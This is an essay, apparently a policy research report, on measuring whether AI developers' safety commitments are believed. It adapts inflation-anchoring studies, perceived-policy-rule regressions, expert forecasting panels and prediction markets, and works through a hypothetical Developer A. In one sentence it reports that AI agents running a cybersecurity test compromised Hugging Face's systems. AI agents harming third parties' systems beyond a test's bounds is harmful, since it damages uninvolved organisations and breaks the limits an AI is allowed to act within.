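Dovern and Kenny also estimated how much changes in forecasters' shorter-term forecasts pass through to their long-term ones. When a forecaster's two-year forecast rose by one percentage point, their five-year forecast rose by about 0.18 points. Changes in one-year forecasts had almost no effect. Forecasters also responded to the bank's record, raising their long-run forecasts by about 0.15 points for each point by which average inflation over the previous five years had exceeded those forecasts. None of these links changed significantly after 2007.

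### Estimating the anchor in 44 economies

Good five-year forecasts are scarce outside rich countries. Mehrotra and Yetman (2018), in *Decaying Expectations*, found a way to use shorter ones. The firm Consensus Economics asks forecasters about inflation in a given calendar year up to 24 times, monthly from the January of the year before. Early forecasts for different years tend to look alike, because forecasters know little about the particular year and fall back on what they think is normal. Later forecasts follow the latest data. Mehrotra and Yetman modelled the forecast made h months before the end of the year as

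forecast = α(h) × anchor + [1 − α(h)] × latest inflation + error,

with α(h) = 1 − exp(−(h/b)ᶜ). The parameters b and c set how fast the weight on the anchor fades as the year approaches. This has the same structure as Bomfim and Rudebusch's formula, but the researchers estimate the anchor from the forecasts and don't assume that it equals the official target. With the US estimates for 2010–14, the weight on the anchor is about 0.94 at 24 months, 0.69 at six months and 0.30 at one month.

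The 44 economies produced 88 per cent of world output in 2014. The median anchor for 2010–14 was 2.6 per cent. It was 1.9 per cent in the United States, 1.7 in the euro area, 0.4 in Japan and 6.8 in India. Mehrotra and Yetman found no anchor in Argentina and Venezuela, because forecasters there were mostly extrapolating recent inflation. These results show that expectations can settle firmly on a number other than the one the central bank wants, although people often treat anchoring and agreement with the target as the same thing.

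The method needs several years of forecasts for each estimate and is slow to detect a change. This is a serious drawback for AI commitments because developers may revise them often. Anthropic, for example, revises its policy so often that a five-year window would average over different promises.

### Firms in New Zealand

All of this evidence comes from people who are paid to follow central banks. New Zealand's central bank pioneered inflation targeting in 1989, and 25 years later the country's professional forecasters expected inflation of 2.1 per cent over the following five to ten years, almost exactly the 2 per cent target. In *Inflation Targeting Does Not Anchor Inflation Expectations*, Kumar, Coibion and colleagues (2015) instead surveyed people who set prices and wages, recruiting managers at 3,153 firms in late 2013 and surveying many of them again later.

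The managers' answers failed every test of anchoring. In 2014 they expected inflation to average 3.4 per cent over the following five to ten years. About a fifth of them answered 2 per cent, and another fifth answered 5 per cent. The standard deviation across managers was 2.4 percentage points, and each manager was also very uncertain about their own forecast. Many revised their one-year forecasts by five points or more between rounds, although inflation had been stable.

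Managers who expected inflation to be one percentage point higher over the next year expected it to be 0.70 points higher over the following five to ten years. Some link is unavoidable, because a manager's view of the longer period may include their view of next year, but Kumar and colleagues calculate that this would explain a slope of only 0.1 to 0.2. Their slope isn't strictly comparable with Dovern and Kenny's figure of 0.18, because it compares different managers at one time, while the 0.18 is based on revisions by the same forecasters.

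Managers seem to have been unaware of the central bank's inflation target rather than unwilling to believe the bank. The vast majority thought that the bank could control inflation, but only 30 per cent could pick the governor's name from a list of four, and very few could state the target. In a related experiment, managers who were told the target moved their forecasts towards it.

People who think a developer is unlikely to withhold a dangerous model may distrust the developer, or they may never have heard that it promised to withhold one. A survey can distinguish these explanations by asking respondents what they know about the promise, showing them its text, and then asking again how likely the developer is to withhold the model.

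The audience also matters for more recent evidence. Bundick, Smith and Van der Meer (*Maintaining the Anchor*, 2024) used long-term interest rates to argue that inflation targeting kept expectations anchored when inflation surged after 2020. Their evidence is about bond investors, who are more like the professional forecasters than like the managers.

### Applying the measures to Developer A

Suppose five forecasters state their belief in compliance, the probability that Developer A's promise will be in force and honoured if its trigger occurs within the year. They give 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.56. A rival then releases a comparable model without waiting for outside approval. When the organiser asks again, the forecasters give, in the same order, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the mean falls to 0.44.

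| Measure | Calculation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from target | 1 − mean | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Weight on the promise (λ) | (mean − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Disagreement | standard deviation across forecasters | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Probability inside the band | mean | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Pass-through | fall in one-year belief / fall in three-month belief | – | 0.40 |

The target here is a probability of 1, because Developer A promised to withhold the model every time. Inflation can be above or below its target, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the distance from the target is just 1 minus the mean forecast.

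The weight λ also shows how far the promise moved forecasters' expectations, but calculating it requires a starting point. For inflation, this was last year's rate. For Developer A, the natural starting point is the probability forecasters would have given to it withholding the model if it had never promised to, which the table assumes is 0.2. The mean forecast of 0.56 then closes 45 per cent of the gap between 0.2 and full compliance, so λ is 0.45. If the starting point were 0.4, perhaps because forecasters thought a faulty model would lose Developer A customers, the same mean would give a λ of only 0.27. Official statistics supply last year's inflation, but no one publishes this probability, so the survey organiser would have to ask forecasters for it.

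Disagreement rose because the two most trusting forecasters kept their estimates the same and the other three each lowered theirs by 0.2. If all five had lowered their estimates by 0.12, the mean would be the same but disagreement would have stayed at 0.19. A uniform fall suggests that everyone saw the same bad news, while a split suggests that some forecasters think the promise depends on what rivals do and others think it doesn't. Developer A might be able to settle that question by clarifying the promise's text.

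The organiser can see this only by surveying the same forecasters in each round. If the two most trusting forecasters had skipped the second round and nobody had changed their mind, the mean would have fallen to 0.43, and the rival's release would have appeared to damage Developer A's credibility.

With a yes-or-no promise, only one outcome lies inside the band, so the probability inside the band is the forecaster's belief that the developer will comply. But a single probability, such as 0.6, has no separate spread to measure, so the survey could not detect a change like the one in the euro area, where the mean held roughly steady while uncertainty grew. A graded question would recover some of this information. The organiser could ask forecasters to divide their probability among no breach, release up to 30 days before the evaluator's approval, release 31 to 90 days before, and release more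 than 90 days before or without approval. The answers would then show growing fear of a flagrant breach even if the probability of any breach stayed the same.

To compute pass-through, the organiser also has to ask about a shorter horizon. Suppose belief in compliance for a trigger in the next three months fell from 0.65 to 0.35. Belief for the whole year fell by 0.12, so pass-through is 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40. As in New Zealand, part of this is arithmetic, because the year includes the next three months. If the trigger is equally likely to come in any quarter, the original answers imply a belief of 0.53 for the last nine months, since 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.53 = 0.56. The new answers imply 0.47. Belief about the later period therefore fell by 0.06, and pass-through without the overlap is 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20. Most of the fall in belief was about the next three months. However, one rival's release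 provides only a single observation, compared with the 1,180 that Dovern and Kenny had.

None of these measures shows which part of the promise forecasters had begun to doubt. The mean would fall to 0.44 if forecasters still put the chance of the promise surviving unrevised at 0.8 but lowered the chance of Developer A then honouring it from 0.7 to 0.55. It would also fall to 0.44 if they kept the second probability at 0.7 and lowered the first to about 0.63. Asking for both probabilities in each round would show which had changed, with little extra effort.

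### The AI panels that exist

The closest equivalent to the ECB's survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run monthly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, in which 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the public and 60 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. It tells forecasters in advance how each question will be settled, and often asks for a range as well as a best guess. On the questions where the total variation in forecasts could be broken down, about half came from uncertainty within individuals and half from disagreement between them.

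LEAP can also track how forecasters' views change. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a first-round question about how important AI will be by 2040 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Among the 264 people who answered both times, experts' ratings rose by 0.20 points on a scale of technological importance and superforecasters' by 0.39. The same design would work for questions about a safety commitment.

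However, the questions are mostly about what AI will do. The published results of the two rounds from April to June 2026 include no forecast of whether a named developer will keep a named commitment. The closest question, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), was about governments. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some forecasters who expected this to take longer argued that voluntary restraint by companies would make such restrictions unnecessary. They evidently had a view about whether companies would hold back, but they expressed it only in their written reasons, without a probability.

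Surveys of AI researchers are less relevant to measuring whether safety commitments are believed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a series led by Katja Grace in which the median forecast for human-level AI moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. These forecasts help estimate when a commitment might be triggered, but not what the developer would do next.

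*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they expected different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. The same analysis could show whether forecasters who disagree about a pause differ over whether the threshold will be reached or over how the developer would respond. The next section discusses how much they think that response depends on conditions such as competition.

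Polls of general opinion measure beliefs less precisely. Murphy and colleagues note that the Pew Research Center asks people for their opinions of AI's impact over the next twenty years, but not in a way that lets later events show who was right. LEAP includes a similar question, on which 42 per cent of the public and 57.5 per cent of experts expected a positive effect on the United States. A poll on whether people trust AI companies has the same limitation. Someone who answers "not much" may doubt the companies' honesty, their competence or the technology itself, and may not know of any promise the companies have made. Such a poll could show a change in public mood, but nobody could convert its results into a figure comparable with 0.56.

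### Who answers, and why they should answer honestly

People who agree to join a panel may differ from those who decline. In LEAP, 28 per cent of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about risks from AI, compared with 14 per cent of those invited. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 8 per cent of respondents, compared with 18 per cent of those invited. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, and their main results hardly changed.

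That is reassuring about forecasts of AI progress, but less so about forecasts of a company's honesty. Reweighting assumes that the laboratory staff who answer resemble those who don't, but staff who most doubt their employer's promises might be the least willing to answer a question about those promises. It is also unclear whom a panel on Developer A should represent. Regulators, customers and investors may each act on their own beliefs, so publishing a figure for each group would be better than blending them.

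Weak incentives are harder to fix. Many surveys pay people the same whatever they answer, so respondents can answer carelessly or use their answers to make a point. LEAP ties rewards to accuracy through proper scoring rules, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. The Brier score, for example, penalises a forecast p by (1 − p)² if the event happens and by p² if it doesn't. Someone who believes that Developer A would comply with probability 0.56 expects a penalty of 0.246 from reporting 0.56 and 0.362 from reporting 0.9.

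Nobody can score a forecast about a promise whose trigger never occurs. If the trigger has a 0.5 chance of occurring, the expected penalty for exaggerating falls from 0.116 to 0.058. If the chance is 0.05, the penalty falls to 0.006, so the forecaster has little to lose by flattering or attacking Developer A.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested a remedy called reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict what other forecasters will say. On questions with known answers, people scored this way were as accurate as people scored on the outcome, and both groups were more accurate than a control group scored neither way. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends measures of this kind for events on which feedback is slow or never comes. The method might work less well for credibility, because if everybody privately doubts Developer A but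 thinks the others trust it, reciprocal scoring rewards them for reporting trust.

LEAP asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer, 23 per cent, is therefore a predicted share of the panel, which readers can easily mistake for the probability of rapid progress. The institute first reported the figure as that probability. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute corrected the wording after criticism from readers.

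How forecasters are paid also affects their answers. A prize for only the best forecaster encourages extreme answers, because a cautious forecast seldom comes first. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* describes a milder scheme, which pays panellists a flat $200 for completing a six-month stage and a further $300 if they are in the top tier for accuracy. For Developer A, an organiser could score the panel on related events that are certain to be settled, such as whether the company publishes a promised report on time, and give more weight to forecasters who do well. Nobody has shown that skill at predicting small promises carries over to large ones, as this weighting assumes.

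Many of the best-informed forecasters have ties to developers. Of LEAP's 76 industry experts, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Murphy and colleagues found few significant differences between industry experts and others, but they were comparing views about AI progress, where employees have less reason to be loyal than when judging their employer's commitments. If the forecaster who gave 0.8 works for Developer A, leaving that person out lowers the mean from 0.56 to 0.50. If the one who gave 0.3 works for a rival, leaving out both raises it to 0.57. With a panel this small, the choice of whom to leave out affects the mean more than many real events would.

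Excluding everyone with a tie to a developer would discard people who know how the company makes its decisions. The organiser could instead ask panellists to declare employment, shareholdings and funding, keep individual answers anonymous so that employees can be frank, and publish the mean with and without those who have a tie. The organiser should also declare its own funding. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* reports that the grant-maker recommended $1,071,000 over two years for the institute's AI panel, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. A developer that scored badly would probably cite the grant, although it doesn't make the forecasts wrong.

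## Estimating how outsiders think a developer would act under pressure

Developer A has committed to a rule that it will withhold any model that crosses the threshold before the evaluator has approved its safeguards. Forecasters put the probability that it will comply at 0.56 on average. They could be picturing a company that would behave the same way whatever its rivals did, or one that would keep its word only while doing so required little sacrifice, and the average doesn't show which.

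Monetary economists face this problem when they ask how outsiders expect a central bank to react to a boom or a burst of inflation. They study the perceived policy rule, which is how outsiders believe the bank responds to economic conditions. They can estimate it from ordinary forecasts, without asking anyone about the rule.

### Recovering a rule from forecasts

*Perceptions about Monetary Policy* (Bauer, Pflueger and Sunderam, 2024) uses the Blue Chip Financial Forecasts, a monthly survey in which 30 to 50 institutions forecast US interest rates up to five quarters ahead and state the growth and inflation they are assuming. The sample covers 461 surveys from January 1985 to May 2023, with about 120,000 individual forecasts. The researchers used the growth forecasts to calculate each institution's expected output gap, the percentage by which an economy's output is above or below the level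 it can sustain.

For each month's survey they then estimated

interest-rate forecast = a + γ × (output-gap forecast) + β × (inflation forecast) + error,

with a separate constant a for each forecaster, which absorbs that forecaster's views about normal interest rates and inflation. The coefficient γ is the number of percentage points by which forecasters think the Federal Reserve would raise its interest rate for each extra point of output gap. The coefficient β is the same thing for inflation.

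Suppose two forecasters both think that the Federal Reserve sets its rate at half the output gap. One expects a gap of 2 per cent and so forecasts a rate of 1 per cent. The other expects a gap of 4 per cent and forecasts a rate of 2 per cent. If we plot each forecaster's expected rate against their expected gap, the line through the two points has a slope of 0.5, which is the rule they both attribute to the Fed. If both had expected a gap of 2 per cent, both would have forecast a rate of 1 per cent, and nobody could have told from those forecasts what they thought the Fed would do in a stronger economy. The method therefore needs forecasts that assume different conditions, which can come from forecasters who disagree about the economy or from one forecaster's predictions for several quarters.

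The older approach compares a central bank's past interest rates with past conditions, which shows how the bank behaved but not what people expect of it. These differed after the Federal Reserve said in 2011 that it would keep rates near zero until at least mid-2013. The perceived γ fell to zero immediately. An estimate based on the previous seven years of data didn't reach zero until 2015, by which time forecasters expected the bank to respond to the economy again. AI developers have faced so few triggers that the older approach would have almost no data to use.

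### How beliefs about the rule changed

The perceived γ averaged about 0.5 but ranged from 0 to about 1.5. It tended to be high before and during periods when the Federal Reserve was raising rates, and low when it was cutting them or financial markets were turbulent.

Bauer and colleagues also measured how γ changed after the bank surprised investors. They used 323 announcements from 1988 to 2019 and measured each surprise by the movement of interest-rate futures in the half hour around the announcement. When the economy was strong, an unexpected tightening of one percentage point raised γ by roughly 0.7, with the effect peaking after six to nine months. When the economy was weak, the same surprise lowered γ by somewhat more. (Actual surprises are much smaller than a full point.) Raising rates in a boom suggests that the bank responds strongly to the economy, while raising them in a slump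 suggests that it doesn't. By a rough calculation, about half of the variation in these surprises came from uncertainty about the rule.

The same logic applies to an AI developer. If Developer A delays a model when no rival is ahead of it, forecasters learn little about how it would act under competition. They would learn much more if it delayed a model when a rival was six months ahead.

### What can bias the estimate

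The most obvious threat is reverse causation. A forecaster who expects the Federal Reserve to raise rates for an unrelated reason will also expect output to fall as a result, so the bank looks less responsive than the forecaster believes it is. When Bauer and colleagues corrected for this, the average γ rose from 0.43 to 0.57, but its movements over time hardly changed. They also checked bond prices and found that interest rates reacted two or even three times as strongly to economic news when γ was near the top of its range as when it was near the bottom. Reverse causation can't explain that difference, because the economy can't respond to interest rates within a day.

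Forecasters may also disagree about the rule. The regression still recovers their average belief, as long as those who think the bank is more responsive don't also have systematically different views of the economy. Estimating a separate rule for each forecaster and averaging the results gave a series that had a correlation of 0.81 with the original. Leaving out a condition that matters to the bank can also distort the estimate, but adding forecasts of credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier companies pay) made little difference.

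Too little variation is harder to correct. Inflation had been low and stable for so long that the surveys contained little evidence of how forecasters thought the Federal Reserve would respond to a large rise. So although β stayed near zero for most of the period, this doesn't necessarily mean forecasters thought the Federal Reserve didn't care about inflation.

### When forecasters began to expect a strong response

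The inflation that followed the pandemic provided the missing variation. *Changing Perceptions and Post-Pandemic Monetary Policy* (Bauer, Pflueger and Sunderam, 2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, extends the estimates to April 2024. In September 2021 forecasters disagreed widely about how high inflation would be, but those who forecast higher inflation did not forecast higher interest rates, so β was still close to zero. By June 2023 β was close to one, meaning that each extra percentage point of expected inflation went with about one extra percentage point on the expected interest rate.

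The change came only after the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022. β started to rise straight away in a version of the rule that allows for gradual rate changes, but stayed near zero until early 2023 in the simpler version. Bond investors also changed their minds late. In May 2021, core inflation, which excludes food and energy, was almost half a point above forecasts. This was the largest surprise in the sample, yet the yield on two-year government bonds did not move. After March 2022, a surprise of 0.10 points typically moved that yield by about 0.10 points.

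Bauer and colleagues considered three explanations for the delay, two of which fit the evidence poorly. The first is that forecasters expected inflation to fade without any response. But the half of the panel that expected higher inflation in July 2021 predicted almost the same path for interest rates as the other half. The second is that forecasters knew the Federal Reserve meant to tolerate some extra inflation to make up for earlier shortfalls, as its 2020 strategy allowed. In that case, long-term interest rates should have reacted to inflation news in 2021, but they barely did. Beliefs about the European Central Bank also shifted late, although it had no such strategy.

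The researchers favour the third explanation, that forecasters learned the rule by watching the bank act. They calculate that the surprises of 2022 and 2023 could have raised β by 0.27 to 0.54 at the peak. The actual rise was about 0.32 in the gradual version and 0.89 in the simple one, so learning from actions could explain much of it, though the calculation is rough.

By 2022, the Federal Reserve had published a numerical inflation target for a decade, but professional forecasters did not expect a strong response to inflation until it began raising rates. Forecasters may be just as slow to believe an AI developer that has never had to give something up to keep a safety commitment. Their doubts could also be wrong, as they were about the Federal Reserve, which went on to raise rates faster than at any time in 40 years.

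### Scenarios for Developer A

Copying the regression directly would be unreliable because a delay by Developer A gives its leading rival time to pull ahead. Suppose an organiser asked forecasters how far ahead they expect the rival to be and how likely they think a delay is, and then compared the answers. Forecasters who expected a delay would tend to expect a larger rival lead as a result, so competition could appear to encourage restraint.

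The organiser can avoid this by setting the conditions. For example:

"Suppose a Developer A model narrowly crosses threshold X in 2027, before the evaluator has approved its safeguards. On that day, the leading rival has had a comparable model on the market for three months. What is the chance that the promise is still in force and that Developer A withholds the model until the evaluator approves?"

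The scenario fixes the rival's lead on the day of the trigger, so a later delay can't affect it. Every forecaster answers for all the combinations of two test results and three leads, which also guarantees enough variation. Because each scenario assumes the trigger has occurred, the answers measure belief in compliance. The averages might look like this:

| Test result | Rival level | Rival 3 months ahead | Rival 6 months ahead |
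|---|---|---|---|
| Just over the threshold | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Far over the threshold | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The regression for these answers is

belief in compliance = a + 0.10 × severity − 0.04 × lead + error,

where severity is 1 if the result is far over the threshold and 0 if it is just over, and lead is in months. Each forecaster again has a separate constant, which captures general trust in Developer A. The constants average 0.63. Forecasters think a more alarming result makes the company more likely to hold back, by ten percentage points, and that each month of rival lead makes it less likely to, by four. If they consider all six scenarios equally likely once the trigger occurs, the average is the original 0.56. The straight line is only an approximation and would eventually predict negative probabilities, so the organiser shouldn't extend it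 far beyond six months.

Developer A promised to withhold the model in all these scenarios, so its announced rule is 1 in every cell, with no slope. Other developers' announced rules depend on rivals. OpenAI says that before relaxing its requirements in response to a rival's high-risk release, it would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A scenario about OpenAI should therefore state whether the rival has comparable safeguards as well as how far ahead it is. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises a delay when it has a significant lead, so forecasters who expect no delay when a rival is ahead may have read the policy correctly.

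A developer could remove some of the guesswork by publishing what it would do in each scenario. Bauer and colleagues mention that the Federal Reserve could similarly publish the interest rates it would expect to set under different economic conditions.

Scenarios also help explain changes in the average. When a rival released a comparable model without outside approval, belief in Developer A's compliance fell from 0.56 to 0.44. Forecasters may have thought no worse of the company but expected the rival to lead by six months instead of three, which under the old rule would lower the average by exactly 3 × 0.04 = 0.12. If they still expected a lead of three months, their view of the company must have changed. Repeating the scenarios after the release would show which had happened, because the answers for each lead would stay the same in the first case and fall in the second.

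### When the average hides the hardest case

A slope of four points a month is an average across the panel and may not match any one forecaster's view. Suppose the two most trusting forecasters give the same answers whatever the rival's lead, averaging 0.75, while the other three lower theirs by 0.2 for every three months of lead. The average for those three falls from 0.63 when the rival is level to 0.23 when it is six months ahead.

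The likelihood of each scenario can do more to mislead. Imagine a second company, Developer B, that has made the same promise. Forecasters put belief in its compliance at 0.95 if its rival is level, 0.60 if the rival is three months ahead and 0.25 if it is six months ahead. They think that the chances of these leads, once the trigger occurs, are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Overall belief in compliance is then

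0.80 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.86.

Developer B, at 0.86, looks far more credible than Developer A, at 0.56. But if a rival is six months ahead, forecasters trust Developer B less than Developer A, at 0.25 against 0.44. Developer B's high average mostly reflects a belief that its promise won't come under much strain, so a regulator that relied on that average would be depending on the state of competition as much as on the company.

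Some people would dispute that this case matters most. They could use Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, which is that the least careful developers would then set the pace. And withholding a model may prevent less harm if a rival has already released an equally dangerous one. This argument is about whether Developer A should have made an unconditional promise. It doesn't change what forecasters think the company would do, and they may doubt the promise because they expect the company to find the argument persuasive, as Anthropic did.

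### Testing answers about hypothetical events

Blue Chip forecasters report predictions they make for a living. A panel answering questions about Developer A would be judging events that may never happen, perhaps for the first time, and each person might fill in the missing details differently. Some would notice that only the rival's lead had changed between questions, and lower their answers because the organiser seemed to expect it. To check for this, the organiser could show some forecasters only one randomly chosen scenario each. If belief fell by about four points a month across those people too, the layout of the questions would be unlikely to explain the slope.

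Scoring the scenarios that do occur gives forecasters a reason to be careful. OpenAI's Astra model shows how this could work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold, and that it was pausing internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. It said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, its safeguards were now sufficient, and it would limit access to the strongest cyber functions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests, is dated 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

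Suppose that in July someone had asked forecasters how likely OpenAI was to hold a model back in this situation until it judged the safeguards sufficient. The answers could have been scored by September, and forecasters who gave high probabilities would have scored well. But OpenAI itself decided whether the safeguards were sufficient, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the release timing had been unclear, so outsiders couldn't measure the delay against an earlier date.

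Few people would have thought to include a recent security incident as a condition, but OpenAI's two-week training pause came after one. AI agents running a cybersecurity test had compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a scenario had mentioned only the capability result, readers would have attributed to that result caution that the incident partly caused. Adding the incident as a third condition would fix this but double the number of scenarios from six to twelve, so the organiser could give each forecaster a random half. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported that GPT-6.1 was likely to be late, which may be a second case within weeks of the first.

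At most one scenario per promise can occur in a given year, so scoring is an even weaker incentive here than for the promise as a whole. If the trigger has a 0.5 chance of occurring and the three leads are equally likely, an answer about a six-month lead has a one in six chance of being scored. Pooling promises from several developers would help, since with twelve similar promises the organiser could expect to score two such answers each year. Actual leads will seldom be exactly three or six months, so the questions should use ranges and name someone to decide which range applies.

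The organiser can check forecasts for consistency before any event occurs. A forecaster who gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for the three leads can't consistently give 0.9 as the overall probability of compliance, because no weighted average of those answers can exceed 0.8. If the forecaster considers the leads equally likely, the overall answer has to be 0.6. The organiser can point out the conflict and ask which answer the forecaster wants to change. These checks catch carelessness better than bias, because a forecaster who wants to flatter Developer A could pass them by reporting 0.9 for every lead and 0.9 overall.

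## What prediction markets can show

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so mistakes cost them money. A forecaster on a panel loses little by being careless about a promise that may never be tested. The market also gives a new price with each trade, whereas a panel reports monthly or quarterly. Economists have begun to compare these prices with the usual surveys of inflation and interest rates, and traders have already bet on whether AI developers will pause.

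### From a price to a probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if Developer A's promise delays a release within the year, and nothing if it doesn't. Anyone who puts the chance at 28 per cent expects to collect 28 cents on average, so they will buy the contract for less than that and sell it for more. If most of the money belongs to people who agree, the price will settle near 28 cents, and we can read it as a probability of 28 per cent.

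Fees make this reading less precise. If each trade costs a cent, a trader who believes the probability is 0.28 would not profit from buying at 27.5 cents or selling at 28.5, so the price can move within that range without anyone correcting it.

Long horizons distort prices more, especially when the event is unlikely. Suppose a contract on a pause costs 4 cents and a trader is sure the true chance is 1 per cent. To bet against the pause, the trader pays 96 cents for a contract that returns $1 if no pause occurs. The expected payoff is 99 cents, a return of 3.1 per cent. If the contract has a year to run, government bonds pay 4 per cent and the exchange pays no interest on the money it holds, the trader does better with bonds, so the price stays at four times the true probability. Some people also like cheap bets with large payoffs, which pushes the prices of unlikely events up further.

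Traders may also pay extra for insurance. An investor in chip makers would lose money if a large AI developer stopped training, and could buy contracts on a pause to offset the loss. Let p be the true probability of a pause, and let m be how much more a dollar is worth to traders if the pause happens than if it doesn't. The price is then

q = pm / (pm + 1 − p).

If p is 0.10 and m is 1.5, the contract costs 14 cents. Economists call q a risk-neutral probability because it equals p only if traders don't care about risk (m = 1). The gap between q and p reflects a risk premium.

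Prices on different exchanges can differ for such reasons even when traders' beliefs are the same. In June 2026, Prediction Hunt's *Anthropic Equity Stake Odds Drop to 23%* reported that the chance of the US government taking a stake in Anthropic before 2027 was 26 per cent on Kalshi and 20 per cent on Polymarket. If the two contracts had identical rules, a trader could have bought "yes" for 20 cents on Polymarket and "no" for 74 cents on Kalshi, and collected $1 whatever happened. But 6 cents is a small reward for paying two sets of fees, locking up 94 cents for up to six months and risking that the exchanges would settle the question differently.

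### Money, play money and unpaid forecasts

People bet real money on both Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi opened in 2021 under US federal regulation, and professional trading firms stand ready to buy and sell its contracts. Polymarket operates in a legal grey area, according to *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff working paper.

Manifold uses play money. Its traders compete for standing, so they lose little from a bad bet, but they also have no reason to use bets there as insurance. Metaculus has no trading. Its users submit probabilities, and the site combines them into one figure. That figure contains no fees, interest or risk premium, and a rich user can't move it by betting more. It is more like a panel survey than a market price, and it shares the survey's weakness that nobody loses money by leaving an old forecast in place.

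### Kalshi's record on the economy

Diercks and colleagues tested Kalshi's contracts on inflation, unemployment and the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Many of these pay $1 if a number is above a stated level, so the prices of contracts with different levels give a probability distribution for that number. In July 2025, the last traded price was 40 cents for a contract on the interest rate being above 4 per cent in December, and 22 cents for one on it being above 4.25 per cent. The difference implies an 18 per cent chance that the rate would be above 4 per cent but no higher than 4.25. If nobody traded a contract on a given day, the researchers used its last price.

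The table shows the average size of the forecast error on the day of the announcement, in percentage points. The benchmark is Bloomberg's survey of economists for the first three rows and interest-rate futures for the last.

| Forecast | Benchmark | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 |
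| Federal Reserve interest rate | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

Kalshi's forecasts were never significantly less accurate than the benchmark. They were more accurate for headline inflation, although the median forecast's advantage was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Its interest-rate forecasts about 150 days before a Federal Reserve meeting were roughly as accurate as those in the New York Fed's survey of professionals.

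The perfect score in the last row is less impressive than it looks because it depends on one meeting, in September 2024. Traders were unsure whether the Federal Reserve would cut interest rates by a quarter or half a point, and leaned towards the half-point cut that followed. Futures show only an average expectation, which can't match a decision made in quarter-point steps unless traders are certain. Kalshi's own average did no better than the futures.

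The paper also contains some evidence of bias. If the probabilities were right, one outcome in ten would fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, one in ten in the next tenth, and so on. Core inflation and interest rates fitted this pattern. Low readings of headline inflation and unemployment were slightly more common than prices implied, which suggests that prices overstated the risk of high readings, though the statistical evidence is borderline. In 2025, Kalshi's prices also implied much higher chances of inflation above 4 per cent, or of a shrinking economy, than professional forecasters gave. Diercks and colleagues suggest that risk premia or differences between amateur traders and professionals may explain this.

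These contracts have big advantages over any contract on an AI company's promises. Official figures provide a new result every month or so, and trading on a single Federal Reserve meeting has often exceeded a million contracts. Even so, contracts on extreme outcomes trade so rarely that their prices become outdated. Most AI safety contracts are similar, since they concern unlikely events and attract few traders.

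### Early bets on a pause

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) asked whether at least one of the three would announce, before 2026, that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. A pause of any length would count. At one point before the question closed, the combined forecast from 85 forecasters was 2.5 per cent, with a range of 1 to 5 per cent.

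Traders on a play-money copy gave less steady answers. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* stood at 12 per cent in one reading, with 57 traders, and 4 per cent in another, with 59. The 12 per cent reading probably came first, since it had fewer traders. Total trading rose from about 9,000 to 14,000 units of play money between the readings, so modest trading was enough to cut the price by two-thirds.

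A price can mean little when almost nobody trades. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* gave a 25 per cent chance of this happening before 2027, but it had only three traders. Its rules were also much looser, since a delayed product or a halt to one model's training would count.

A single forecast of a pause, such as Metaculus' 2.5 per cent, doesn't show whether forecasters distrusted the companies or thought a serious danger unlikely. The forecast also covered pauses that no published promise required.

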